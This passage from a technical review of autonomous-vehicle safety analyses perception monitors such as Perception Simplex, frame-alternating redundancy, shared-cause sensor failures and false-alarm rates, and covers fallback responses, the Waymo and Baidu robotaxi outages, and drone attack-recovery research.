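Whenever either list of obstacles changes, the monitor looks for obstacles that the simple detector found and the neural network missed. For each one, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop. If they could, it brakes the car.

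The monitor stops braking once the network detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, but the monitor can't determine whether it is.

The guarantee applies to obstacles that are standing still or moving away, and only below a maximum speed. This speed follows from the stopping-distance formula:

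v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the delay and D is the distance available for stopping. In the researchers' simulator, a 32-laser lidar could reliably detect the rear of a car only up to about 21 m away. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the maximum speed was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h).

That delay is too short, because the worst times they measured for the detector and the override logic add up to 0.048 s, and waiting for a new scan can add 0.1 s at ten scans a second. With both delays, the maximum speed falls to 16.7 m/s. The example car brakes less hard, and with a total delay of 0.2 s it would have to stay below 14.8 m/s. It would need a better lidar to drive at 20 m/s with this guarantee.

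Bad weather reduces the maximum speed much further. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 100 m would shrink to 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog, and the maximum speed in the simulator would fall to about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s respectively.

### No missed obstacles in the tests

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away to check and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison showed that the detector had located 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found these too. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten, the detector had split one vehicle in two.

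The result is encouraging, but the same obstacles appear in many successive frames, so the number of independent cases is much smaller than 7,565. The system's designers also decided which apparent misses to discount.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stationary vehicle from the neural network's output. In those runs, the car had the same outcomes below the maximum speed as one that braked from the first moment, but it crashed more often above that speed. The detector took 7 ms on average, compared with 69 ms for the main software's segmentation stage.

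These tests cover errors in the neural network, not in the lidar. If an attacker erases the lorry from the scans, the simple detector misses it too. Perception Simplex can also make a ghost more dangerous. If the main software rejects a lidar ghost because the camera shows an empty road, only the simple detector reports an obstacle, so the monitor brakes for it.

### Does cooperation create a new dependence?

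Perception Simplex can also brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's lane, because its detector doesn't know where the lanes are. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the monitor and the neural network exchange information.

The monitor gets the lane positions from the network. If a missed obstacle is in the car's own lane, the monitor brakes as before. If it is in the next lane, the monitor only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles further away. The monitor also sends missed obstacles to the planner, which can then propose a new path. The monitor checks this path and brakes if it is unsafe.

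The researchers tested the lane information in a simulator without other traffic, with ten runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time with the unprotected network and always stopped with Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car didn't need to stop, but it completed one of ten journeys with Perception Simplex and seven with Synergistic Simplex. Completed journeys took about 15 s with either design, compared with 10.5 s with the unprotected network.

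That network couldn't accept obstacles from the monitor, so the researchers tested replanning in another simulator. There the car completed 29 of 39 journeys past an obstacle in its lane. Replanning doesn't weaken the protection as long as the monitor itself checks the new path and still has time to brake. At 20 m/s, each 0.1 s of replanning uses up 2 m of the distance available for braking.

Using lane information creates a new dependence on the network. Suppose the network misses the lorry and places the lane markings 3 m too far to one side. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex may wrongly locate the lorry in the next lane, release the accelerator and hit it.

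The paper calculates the added risk. Let f₁ be the probability that wrong lanes alone lead to an unsafe plan, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle leads to one when there is no monitor, and f₃ the probability that wrong lanes mislead the monitor. The last column uses the example values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

| Design | Risk when lanes and obstacle are both wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
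| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when the detected lanes are wrong. But the extra risk is large if wrong lanes often mislead the monitor, as in the example. How much it matters depends on how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together.

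The paper treats the lane output and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. In the tested car, however, one neural network produces both from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a fault inside the network could corrupt both at once. The paper proves that the monitor must not use the output of an earlier stage on which obstacle detection depends. Errors from a stage that both share could reach the monitor through the lane output in much the same way.

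None of the tests included incorrect lane output, because the researchers assumed lane detection and all sensors worked correctly. A safer version could calculate the car's path from its speed and steering angle, and brake for anything on that path regardless of the lane output.

### DiverseAV: alternate frames for two copies

*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) proposes DiverseAV, a system that needs fewer computing resources than full duplication. It runs two copies of the driving software on one computer, sending odd-numbered sensor frames to one copy and even-numbered frames to the other. If the copies' steering, accelerator or brake commands differ too much, DiverseAV raises an alarm.

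Successive frames show almost the same scene, so two healthy copies give similar commands. But many of the bits in the data still differ. If a pixel's three colour values each change from 95 to 96, the picture looks the same, but 18 of the pixel's 24 bits change. A damaged circuit is therefore likely to corrupt the two calculations differently. A temporary bit flip usually affects only one copy.

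Each copy processes half the frames, so together they need about as much computing as one ordinary copy, but twice the memory. However, each copy updates only half as often. At ten scans a second, each copy gets a scan every 0.2 s, and in that time a gap closing at 15 m/s shrinks by 3 m.

The researchers injected faults into the processors during simulated drives. For faults in the graphics processor, 87% of DiverseAV's alarms were for real safety violations, and it detected 87% of the violations. The corresponding figures for a single copy with a test for sudden changes were 17% and 52%. DiverseAV raised no alarms in fault-free drives. All the faults injected into the ordinary processor either had no effect or caused a crash that other checks would detect.

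Jha and colleagues excluded sensor faults. A ghost that lasts for one frame reaches only one copy, so the commands may differ enough to raise an alarm. But a ghost that an attacker sustains for many frames reaches both copies, and they brake together as they would for a real vehicle. A dirty lens or a loose lidar also affects every frame.

Alternate frames don't correct programming errors either. To cover both kinds of failure, an engineer could give each copy a different perception network. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) presents using several versions of a program as a promising way to add this diversity, but networks that read the same image still share many errors.

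### Adding sensors

A second lidar keeps working when the first one breaks or comes loose. Zhang and colleagues note that spoofing devices can inject points only within a narrow angle, so an attacker would find it harder to deceive two lidars at opposite corners of the car than two side by side. However, fog weakens both lidars, and two units of the same model share any design flaw.

Weather can disable several sensors of the same kind. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the three pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure, on an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died.

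Airbus also offers a backup speed display that uses the angle of attack instead of pitot pressure, but ice can block angle-of-attack sensors too, as it did before the A320 crash near Perpignan.

Radar complements cameras and lidar well. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes it as largely immune to poor light and resilient in bad weather. Radar has other weaknesses, such as ghost targets caused by signals that bounce off several surfaces. A camera is unlikely to show an object in the same place as a ghost target, so random errors in the two sensors rarely match.

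Information from outside the car can reveal objects that none of its sensors can detect. For example, a roadside camera could report the broken-down lorry while a bend still hides it. The car must work out where the lorry is relative to itself. If false satellite signals have shifted the car's estimate of its position by 3 m, a correct report can seem to place the lorry in the next lane. The radio link may also fail, and many roads have no such camera, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that the road is clear.

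### Hidden links between channels

Two chains of sensors and software, often called channels, can look separate on a diagram and still depend on something they share. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover with a monitor that calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle in five ways, three of which depend on the same lidar. In a majority vote, three wrong results from a faulty lidar would outnumber the other two, so engineers should count the separate sources behind the results rather than the results.

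Power is another common link, because a brief drop in voltage can disturb two processor cores in the same way. *SafeDM* explains that if both cores are in an identical state at that moment, they may make the same error, and comparing their results won't reveal it. *SafeDM* therefore adds a hardware monitor that measures how much the two cores' data and instructions differ. For the duplicated control core considered earlier, agreement between the cores is good evidence only if one disturbance can't corrupt both equally.

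A faulty shared clock can cause the same error in two channels that share no sensors. If the clock jumps by 0.1 s, both channels may place the lorry 2 m from its true position and still agree. Many vehicles also set their clock by satellite, so a false satellite signal can affect sensors that aren't used for positioning.

Calibration data specifies where each sensor is and which way it points. Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which heat changed the calibration of both lidar and radar, and others in which vibration moved sensors. Such errors are hard to detect when sensors share a mounting. If a roof bracket holding the camera and the lidar bends by 1 degree, both sensors place an object 60 m away about 1 m to one side of its true position. Their results still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Checking them against a radar in the bumper or against the map could expose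 it, provided the map isn't wrong as well.

Weather can combine with these faults. For example, fog may weaken the camera and lidar while a radar is out of alignment. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies had paid little attention to such combinations. They published 94 programs that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. Engineers can use these programs to test combinations.

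### False satellite positions in correct lidar data

A false satellite position can also corrupt lidar data without an attack on the lidar itself. A rotating lidar takes about 0.1 s to complete a scan, and the example car travels 2 m in that time. The software corrects for this movement by shifting each point to where it would have been if the lidar had recorded the whole scan at once. This correction requires an estimate of the car's movement, which a false satellite position can distort.

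If false satellite positions make the software estimate a speed of 25 m/s instead of 20 m/s, it corrects for 2.5 m of movement during the scan instead of 2 m. This misplaces points from one end of the scan by 0.5 m relative to points from the other end. The detector therefore receives a distorted scan even though the lidar measured every distance correctly.

In 2021, Li and colleagues showed on recorded data that small, calculated changes to a car's estimated trajectory could make lidar detectors miss objects or misplace them. This would be difficult to do on the road. The lidar scans an object ahead during only a small part of each rotation, so a steady speed error mostly shifts the object and barely changes its shape. To distort the shape, an attacker must control the trajectory estimate within a single scan, when the estimate depends mainly on the inertial sensor.

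Engineers can remove this link by correcting lidar scans using only the inertial and wheel-speed sensors. The detector in Perception Simplex avoids most of the problem because it compares points within one column, which the lidar records at almost the same moment.

### Can two channels' failure rates be multiplied?

Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, has promoted a design called True Redundancy. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar. Each builds a complete picture of the surroundings, instead of contributing to one fused list. The company argued that engineers could test each channel separately and multiply the failure rates. By that calculation, if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, both would fail at the same time once in 100 million hours.

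This calculation is flawed because its result depends on the unit of time. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the hourly rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. In minutes, each channel fails once in 600,000, and multiplying gives one joint failure in 360 billion minutes, or 6 billion hours, for the same cars. Engineers should instead multiply the channels' probabilities of failure in a particular situation, such as an encounter with a stationary vehicle.

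Even then, the channels must fail independently. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a weaker condition:

P(both fail) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the channels' failure probabilities, and c measures how far their failures are from being independent. The main argument for a small c is that cameras, radar and lidar measure different physical things and have different weaknesses. Mobileye has also demonstrated a car driving through Jerusalem with only cameras. This shows that the camera channel can work alone, but it doesn't measure c.

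A few shared causes can make c very large. Suppose each channel misses one stationary vehicle in 10,000, and 1% of these misses have a cause that affects both channels, such as fog or a wrong map. Both then miss about one vehicle in a million, which is 100 times the product of their separate rates, so c is 100. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable without removing the shared causes, the joint rate stays at about one in a million, but c rises to 10,000. So a value of c measured on early prototypes can't justify multiplying the rates of a better system.

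Measuring c also removes much of the saving in tests. Showing with 95% confidence that one channel misses fewer than one vehicle in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, as calculated earlier. Showing with the same confidence that both channels miss the same vehicle less than once in 100 million encounters takes about 300 million encounters without a joint miss. Examining only one channel's misses to see whether the other also failed doesn't reduce this total. Engineers would need about 30,000 such misses without a joint failure, and at one miss per 10,000 encounters, collecting them would take about 300 million encounters.

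Separate channels are still useful. If either channel can make the car brake, an attacker with only a laser can't hide the lorry, but can still make the car stop for a ghost. Engineers can also find many errors easily by recording every disagreement between the separate object lists during ordinary driving. A vehicle that both channels miss causes no disagreement, so engineers need a third source to find it, such as a roadside camera or a person who reviews the recordings.

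## What should the vehicle do when a check fails?

When the camera and lidar channels disagree about a lorry, the car has detected a problem, but it must still find the source and choose a response. Some responses depend on knowing the source. For example, the software can't discard a false position until it works out whether the satellite receiver or the lidar supplied it. But if the main computer stops sending commands when there is an obstacle ahead, the car should brake whatever the cause.

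### Five responses and how long they last

Each response relies on some part of the car that still works. The times below are for the example car at 20 m/s.

| Response | What must still be trustworthy | How long it remains safe |
|---|---|---|
| Discard one measurement | The prediction and the next measurements | A few updates of 0.1 s |
| Replace a sensor with a model's prediction | The model and the sensors that feed it | About 7 s for the car's own position, about 1 s for a vehicle ahead |
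| Switch to another module | The backup, its inputs and the switch | As long as the backup works, but a second failure may have no backup |
| Slow down | The brakes, and sensors that reach beyond the stopping distance | Until visibility or traffic gets worse |
| Make a controlled stop | The brakes, the steering and a view of the stopping place | About 10 s of gentle braking, then as long as the place is safe |

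The 7 s figure comes from a small sensor error. Suppose the car loses both its satellite and lidar positions and calculates its path from wheel speed and a rotation sensor that is wrong by 0.1 degrees per second. The heading error grows steadily, so the sideways error grows with the square of the time. After 7.2 s, the sideways error reaches 0.9 m, enough to take the car off the road.

A gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 10 s, but the car slows as the heading error grows, so it drifts only 0.6 m if it brakes immediately. If it waits longer than about 1.6 s to brake, it drifts more than 0.9 m before stopping.

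Predictions for other road users become unreliable sooner. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² while the sensors are blind, it is 3 m closer than predicted after 1 s and 12 m closer after 2 s.

Switching modules lets the car keep driving, as when the QCar switched to a verified backup detector in the hash experiment. Slowing down helps most when the remaining sensors have a short range, because dropping from 20 to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 37.3 to 10.3 m.

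### Time before harm

A detected failure still causes harm if the response comes too late. The car stays safe only if

detection time + decision time + response time < time before harm

The response time ends when the danger stops growing, which is later than when the correct command goes out. Suppose an attacker controls the steering on a straight road and uses the maximum sideways acceleration that the command limit allows, 3 m/s². The car moves 0.9 m sideways in 0.77 s. If the real controller regained control only then, the car would still be moving sideways at 2.3 m/s. To stop the sideways movement within 0.9 m, the controller must take over within 0.55 s and steer back equally hard.

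*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) turns this reasoning into a general test. It divides the time after an attack into phases, such as corrupted, restarting and restored, and calculates how close the machine can come to its safety limit in each. The machine's position and speed at the end of one phase are the starting point for the next.

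The BFT++ design runs differently built versions of the controller, so that an attack on the software makes one of them crash. The crash triggers restoration from a backup. In the worst case, the controller spends two control periods corrupted and two being restored. At 30 ms per period, that is 0.12 s, and the example car would move only about 4 cm sideways before its steering countered the movement.

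Another design, YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), restarts the controller at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has attacked it. If each restart takes 0.2 s and the wheels point straight ahead meanwhile, the controller can run for at most 0.46 s between restarts, so it would spend at least 30% of its time restarting. The method therefore suits machines that react more slowly than a car's steering.

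The car must also return to its normal position before it can withstand another attack. If it has just used up the 0.9 m, a second attack a moment later takes it off the road. The framework excludes spoofing, which a restart wouldn't remove.

### A slow failure and a sudden one

Suppose a satellite fault shifts the example car's estimated position sideways by 0.1 m every second. The error would reach 0.9 m after 9 s. A comparison with the lidar's map position raises an alarm at 0.5 m, after 5 s. The software then takes 0.5 s to compare both positions with the lane markings in the camera image. The markings agree with the lidar, so the software discards the satellite position with 3.5 s to spare.

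In this case, finding the source of the error matters more than responding quickly. If the car started a gentle stop at the alarm but kept steering by the false position, the error would grow by another metre in the 10 s it took to stop, and the car would leave the road.

Suppose the main computer freezes just as a lorry changes lane and reveals the tractor 25 m ahead. The car has 0.42 s before it must brake fully, so there is no time to find out why the computer froze. If a monitor detects the missing commands after 0.1 s, decides in 0.05 s, and the safety controller takes 0.2 s from measurement to braking, the total is 0.35 s and the car avoids the tractor. If the monitor instead used the 0.5 s heartbeat timeout in HALO's recorded example, the total would be 0.75 s and the car would hit the tractor at a relative speed of about 8 m/s.

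### A detector for a blinded camera

The choice of response also depends on how often the check is wrong. Besides their hash experiment, Tsai and colleagues tested a detector for attacks that blind a camera. They aimed a wide laser beam at a QCar's depth camera while a small computer recorded when the laser was on. They collected 45,001 samples of the car's normal behaviour and 43,975 of its behaviour under attack.

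The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier to distinguish normal samples from attack samples. They divided the data into five parts with the same mix of both, and tested each classifier on one part after training it on the other four. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest accuracy, 83.8%. About 80% of its alarms were correct (precision 0.801), and it detected about 89% of the attack samples (recall 0.894).

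These numbers imply about 9,800 false alarms, or 21.7% of the normal samples, and about 4,700 missed attack samples. Tsai and colleagues state that the random forest also had the highest recall, but in their results a simpler classifier, Naive Bayes, detected 92.3% of the attack samples. It also raised false alarms on about 40% of the normal ones.

A later test looks much better. The random forest gives each sample a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers searched for the best alarm threshold. With it set between 0.4 and 0.5, they counted 155 false alarms among 3,893 normal samples (3.98%) and no misses among 13,902 attack samples.

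The researchers don't explain the gap between the two results. If the first test used the common threshold of 0.5, a different threshold can't account for it. The data are a more likely reason. The later test used a single fold of the right size, but 78% of its samples were attacks instead of the expected half or so. The fold may also have come from drives in which the laser's effect was unusually clear. The researchers also chose the threshold and measured its performance on the same samples, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The 21.7% from the full data set is therefore the safer estimate, at least for this small car.

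Even with a false-positive rate of 3.98%, most alarms on the road would be false because attacks are rare there. If one sample in 10,000 came from an attack, the detector would raise about 398 false alarms for each correct one.

### False alarms every hour

A detector that makes ten independent decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 3.98%, about 1,430 of them are false alarms. Engineers can reduce this number with a persistence rule like the one for detected objects, which makes the car respond only after several alarms in a row.

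The table shows the number of decisions per hour at which such a rule would wrongly trigger a response. The last column assumes that errors cluster, with 90% of false alarms immediately followed by another.

| Alarms required in a row | Added delay | 3.98%, independent | 21.7%, independent | 3.98%, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 1,430 | 7,800 | 1,430 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 57 | 1,700 | 1,290 |
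| 3 | 0.2 s | 2.3 | 370 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 0.004 | 17 | 940 |

If errors were independent at a rate of 3.98%, a five-alarm rule would trigger falsely about once in 280 hours. Errors are more likely to cluster, because whatever confuses the detector usually lasts longer than 0.1 s. Low sun can shine into the camera for minutes, and a wet road can reflect it the whole way. In the last column, there are about 140 runs of false alarms an hour, averaging ten alarms each, and most are long enough to trigger even the five-alarm rule. Engineers should therefore count runs of false alarms in recorded drives instead of multiplying probabilities.

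The rule also delays correct alarms, and the delay is longer than the table shows if the detector misses some attack samples. A detector that misses 10.6% of them at random needs about seven decisions on average to produce five alarms in a row.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. If its lidar and radar work, a car can ignore 1,430 camera images an hour, because 96% of the images remain, but even two emergency stops an hour would be too many. A sensible design would have the car discard an image after one alarm, slow down after a longer run of alarms, and stop only if the remaining sensors can't support driving at any useful speed.

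### Stops that an attacker causes

If the car stops whenever its camera is blinded, anyone with a suitable laser can stop it. A perfect detector makes this easier because every attack triggers it. The attacker doesn't need to create a convincing ghost vehicle, only to make the data look wrong enough to fail a check. Similarly, an attacker who can't forge an authentication code may still be able to block genuine commands until the steering unit times out and starts the fallback.

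Stopping can also prolong an attack. If a roadside laser covers 50 m of road, a car that slows to 10 m/s and continues using its lidar and radar leaves the beam within about 5 s. A car that stops may stay in the beam until someone finds the laser, and the next car with the same rule to stop will stop behind it.

A stationary car is an obstacle, like the broken-down lorry. Suppose the example car stops 40 m beyond a bend on a road where others drive at 20 m/s. A driver who comes round the bend, takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² will hit it at about 13 m/s. Stopping is safer on a hard shoulder or in a parking bay, but the car needs working steering and a reliable view of the road for longer to reach one.

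### Robotaxis that blocked the road

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person that crossing is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

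According to the filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 Waymo cars in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of these stops, the car drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire engines and public transport. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

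A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten remote operators each answer two requests a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute instead of 20, the queue grows by five a minute, and a car that asks for help after an hour waits 15 minutes. Testing one car at a dark junction wouldn't reveal this, because the delay comes from many cars sharing the operators.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis blocked each other, so the order in which operators free them matters. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.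 At a hearing in March 2026, summarised by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), the company apologised but declined to say how many remote operators it has per car.

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police reported no injuries and named a "system failure" as the preliminary cause (Zhang Dongfang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected (cited in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic.

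The exact cause is still unclear. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), blames a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which supposedly made every car stop where it was, and reports several rear-end collisions. It names no source for this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had published no cause by September, a month after service resumed in parts of the city.

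Regulators reacted to autonomous cars' dependence on remote help. China suspended new licences for them, Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports. Phoenix describes a draft national standard that would require a car's own computers to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance.

Continuing to drive can also be the wrong response. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November, the company's cars stopped in flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked junctions, and it paused its service there.

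### Recovering without stopping

Researchers have studied how to keep a vehicle moving safely after an attack, mostly with drones and small rovers. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) divides earlier methods into two groups. Methods in the first group replace the false sensor reading with a prediction and keep the normal controller. Those in the second, which includes PID-Piper, use a learned model of the vehicle's movement to correct the commands. With PID-Piper, a vehicle could often complete its journey under attack, but the method didn't account for limits such as a minimum altitude or a forbidden area.

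Dash and colleagues show why such limits matter. They attacked a drone that used an earlier recovery method and was instructed to stay above 25 m. When they disturbed its rotation sensor, the method prevented a crash, but the drone sank to 15 m and kept flying at that height, where it could have hit a building.

SpecGuard trains a neural network in simulation to steer the vehicle as it recovers from an attack, with a reward that falls as the vehicle approaches any limit. It also estimates the vehicle's true state from data recorded before the attack. In tests, 92% of recoveries succeeded, about twice the rate of earlier methods, and the vehicle stayed within all its limits in 87.5% of cases. On real vehicles, it increased the computing load by up to 15%. The version that took control only after an alarm recovered three times faster than one that steered all the time, but it depends on the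 detector. The tests covered attacks on one sensor at a time and excluded false lidar objects and camera attacks, so they don't show how a car could recover from a ghost vehicle.

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) compares two ways for a drone to respond to false satellite data. Dropping the false sensor and using the others worked slightly better than flying entirely on predictions from a physical model. Predictions get worse the longer an attack lasts, as *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also found. The method in that paper combines alerts from several detectors to estimate which sensors are false. It outperformed methods that rely on a Kalman filter's predictions, especially in long attacks, but this result comes only from a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart.

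Discarding false data helps only if the remaining data are accurate enough. In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), software removed the false satellite signals from a smartphone's data and recalculated the phone's position, but the median error was still 75 m. A car needs to know its position to well under a metre.

Drones that measure their distances to each other can recover their positions much more accurately. In simulations for *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), false satellite signals shifted the positions of eight drones by 10.1 m, and the paper's recovery method reduced the error to 0.39 m. The method relies on reference positions that don't come from the satellites. In a separate test, the error was 0.31 m when a quarter of these references were false and 2.27 m when half were, which is almost enough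 to put a car in the oncoming lane.
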